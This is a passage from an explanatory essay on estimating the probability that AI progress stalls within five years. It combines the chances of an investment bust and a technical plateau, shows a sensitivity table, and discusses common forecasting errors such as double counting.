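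The evidence on timing is mostly discouraging. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* compares the ratio of share prices to companies' average past earnings with investors' later returns. High ratios went with clearly lower returns over ten years, but there was no correlation over one year. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* discusses research by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares that boomed and crashed after 1980. He concludes that even an investor who knew for certain there was a bubble should not expect a drastic fall soon.

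*Crying Wolf* found that the Nasdaq typically performed much worse in the one or two years after the paper's index rose. Both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict, because returns can be poor for two years without a crash at a predictable time. Together they support raising the five-year chance of a bust, but not predicting one in 2027.

### Combining the two routes

A stall can happen with or without a bust, so its total chance is the sum of two terms:

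P(stall) = P(bust) × P(stall given bust) + P(no bust) × P(plateau given no bust)

"Given" means that the forecaster estimates the chance of a stall assuming that the bust has, or has not, happened. A future in which a plateau disappoints investors and they withdraw therefore counts only in the first term. Adding the overall chance of a bust to the overall chance of a plateau would count it twice.

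Suppose the chance of a bust within five years is 20 per cent, between the all-years and boom-years estimates for two winters. Suppose a bust would cause a stall half the time, and the chance of a plateau without a bust is 10 per cent. The total chance of a stall or plateau is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value |
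|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bust | 10%, so stall 14% | 20%, so stall 18% | 40%, so stall 26% |
| Chance of a stall given a bust | 25%, so stall 13% | 50%, so stall 18% | 75%, so stall 23% |
| Chance of a plateau given no bust | 5%, so stall 14% | 10%, so stall 18% | 20%, so stall 26% |

The chance of a stall is 7 per cent with all three inputs at their low values and 42 per cent with all three at their high values. Near the middle values, adding ten points to the chance of a bust raises the chance of a stall by four points. Adding ten points to the chance of a stall given a bust raises the total by only two, while adding ten to the chance of a plateau given no bust raises it by eight, because avoiding a bust is four times as likely as having one. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the chance of a technical plateau. Financial history doesn't help estimate that chance, and the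 old AI winters are only a loose analogy.

The 18 per cent estimate seems too low. In the worked example of how spending affects progress, any investment bust pushed progress below half its trend, even when algorithms kept improving as before. Installed chips and AI research assistants might soften the effect, so a stall after a bust is not certain, but a probability of 75 per cent seems easier to defend than 50.

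The second term also leaves out stalls that need neither a bust nor a plateau. If algorithmic progress slows gradually as compute becomes scarcer, two years of spending growth below about 30 per cent a year would halve the rate of progress. That threshold depends on a guess about how quickly ideas get harder to find, but budgets cannot keep more than tripling every year, so slower growth is likely. A forecaster could allow for this by replacing the 10 per cent chance of a plateau with a 20 per cent chance of a stall from any cause other than a bust. Combined with the 75 per cent figure, this brings the total to 31 per cent.

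The total still excludes deliberate pauses. An independent 10 per cent chance of a pause long enough to count as a stall would raise the 18 per cent to 26 and the 31 per cent to 38.

### Common errors

A severe fall in the stock market makes a stall more likely, but it is easily mistaken for a stall itself. If the chance of a severe fall in any six-month period is 5.7 per cent, and these periods are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.943^10, or 44 per cent. Even if every investment bust came with such a fall, a 20 per cent chance of a bust would imply only a 45 per cent chance of one given a fall (20/44). Using the original middle values, a severe fall would raise the chance of a stall from 18 to 28 per cent, so a stall would remain unlikely. AI shares swing more than the market as a whole, so a fall in AI shares alone should move the forecast less.

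In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large AI infrastructure provider to cut spending, but that does not mean the chance of a cut was 52 per cent. If every manager had thought the chance was 51 per cent, all of them might have answered yes. Total spending could also keep growing if one company made a small cut.

Forecasters can also adjust for the same fact twice. The boom-years estimate of 27 per cent is already higher than the all-years one because booms carry more risk, so a forecaster who starts from it and then adds points because AI is booming has counted the boom twice. The same applies to adding points for debt after starting from a set of booms that mostly ran on borrowed money.

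Finally, probabilities for different periods cannot be compared directly. A five-year chance of 18 per cent is a little under 4 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Laplace's 75 per cent covers the whole remaining life of the boom. The deadline also matters, because a bust in 2031 could fall within a five-year forecast but leave too little time for a two-year stall to finish before the period ends. The forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether the stall must be complete by the deadline or only have begun.
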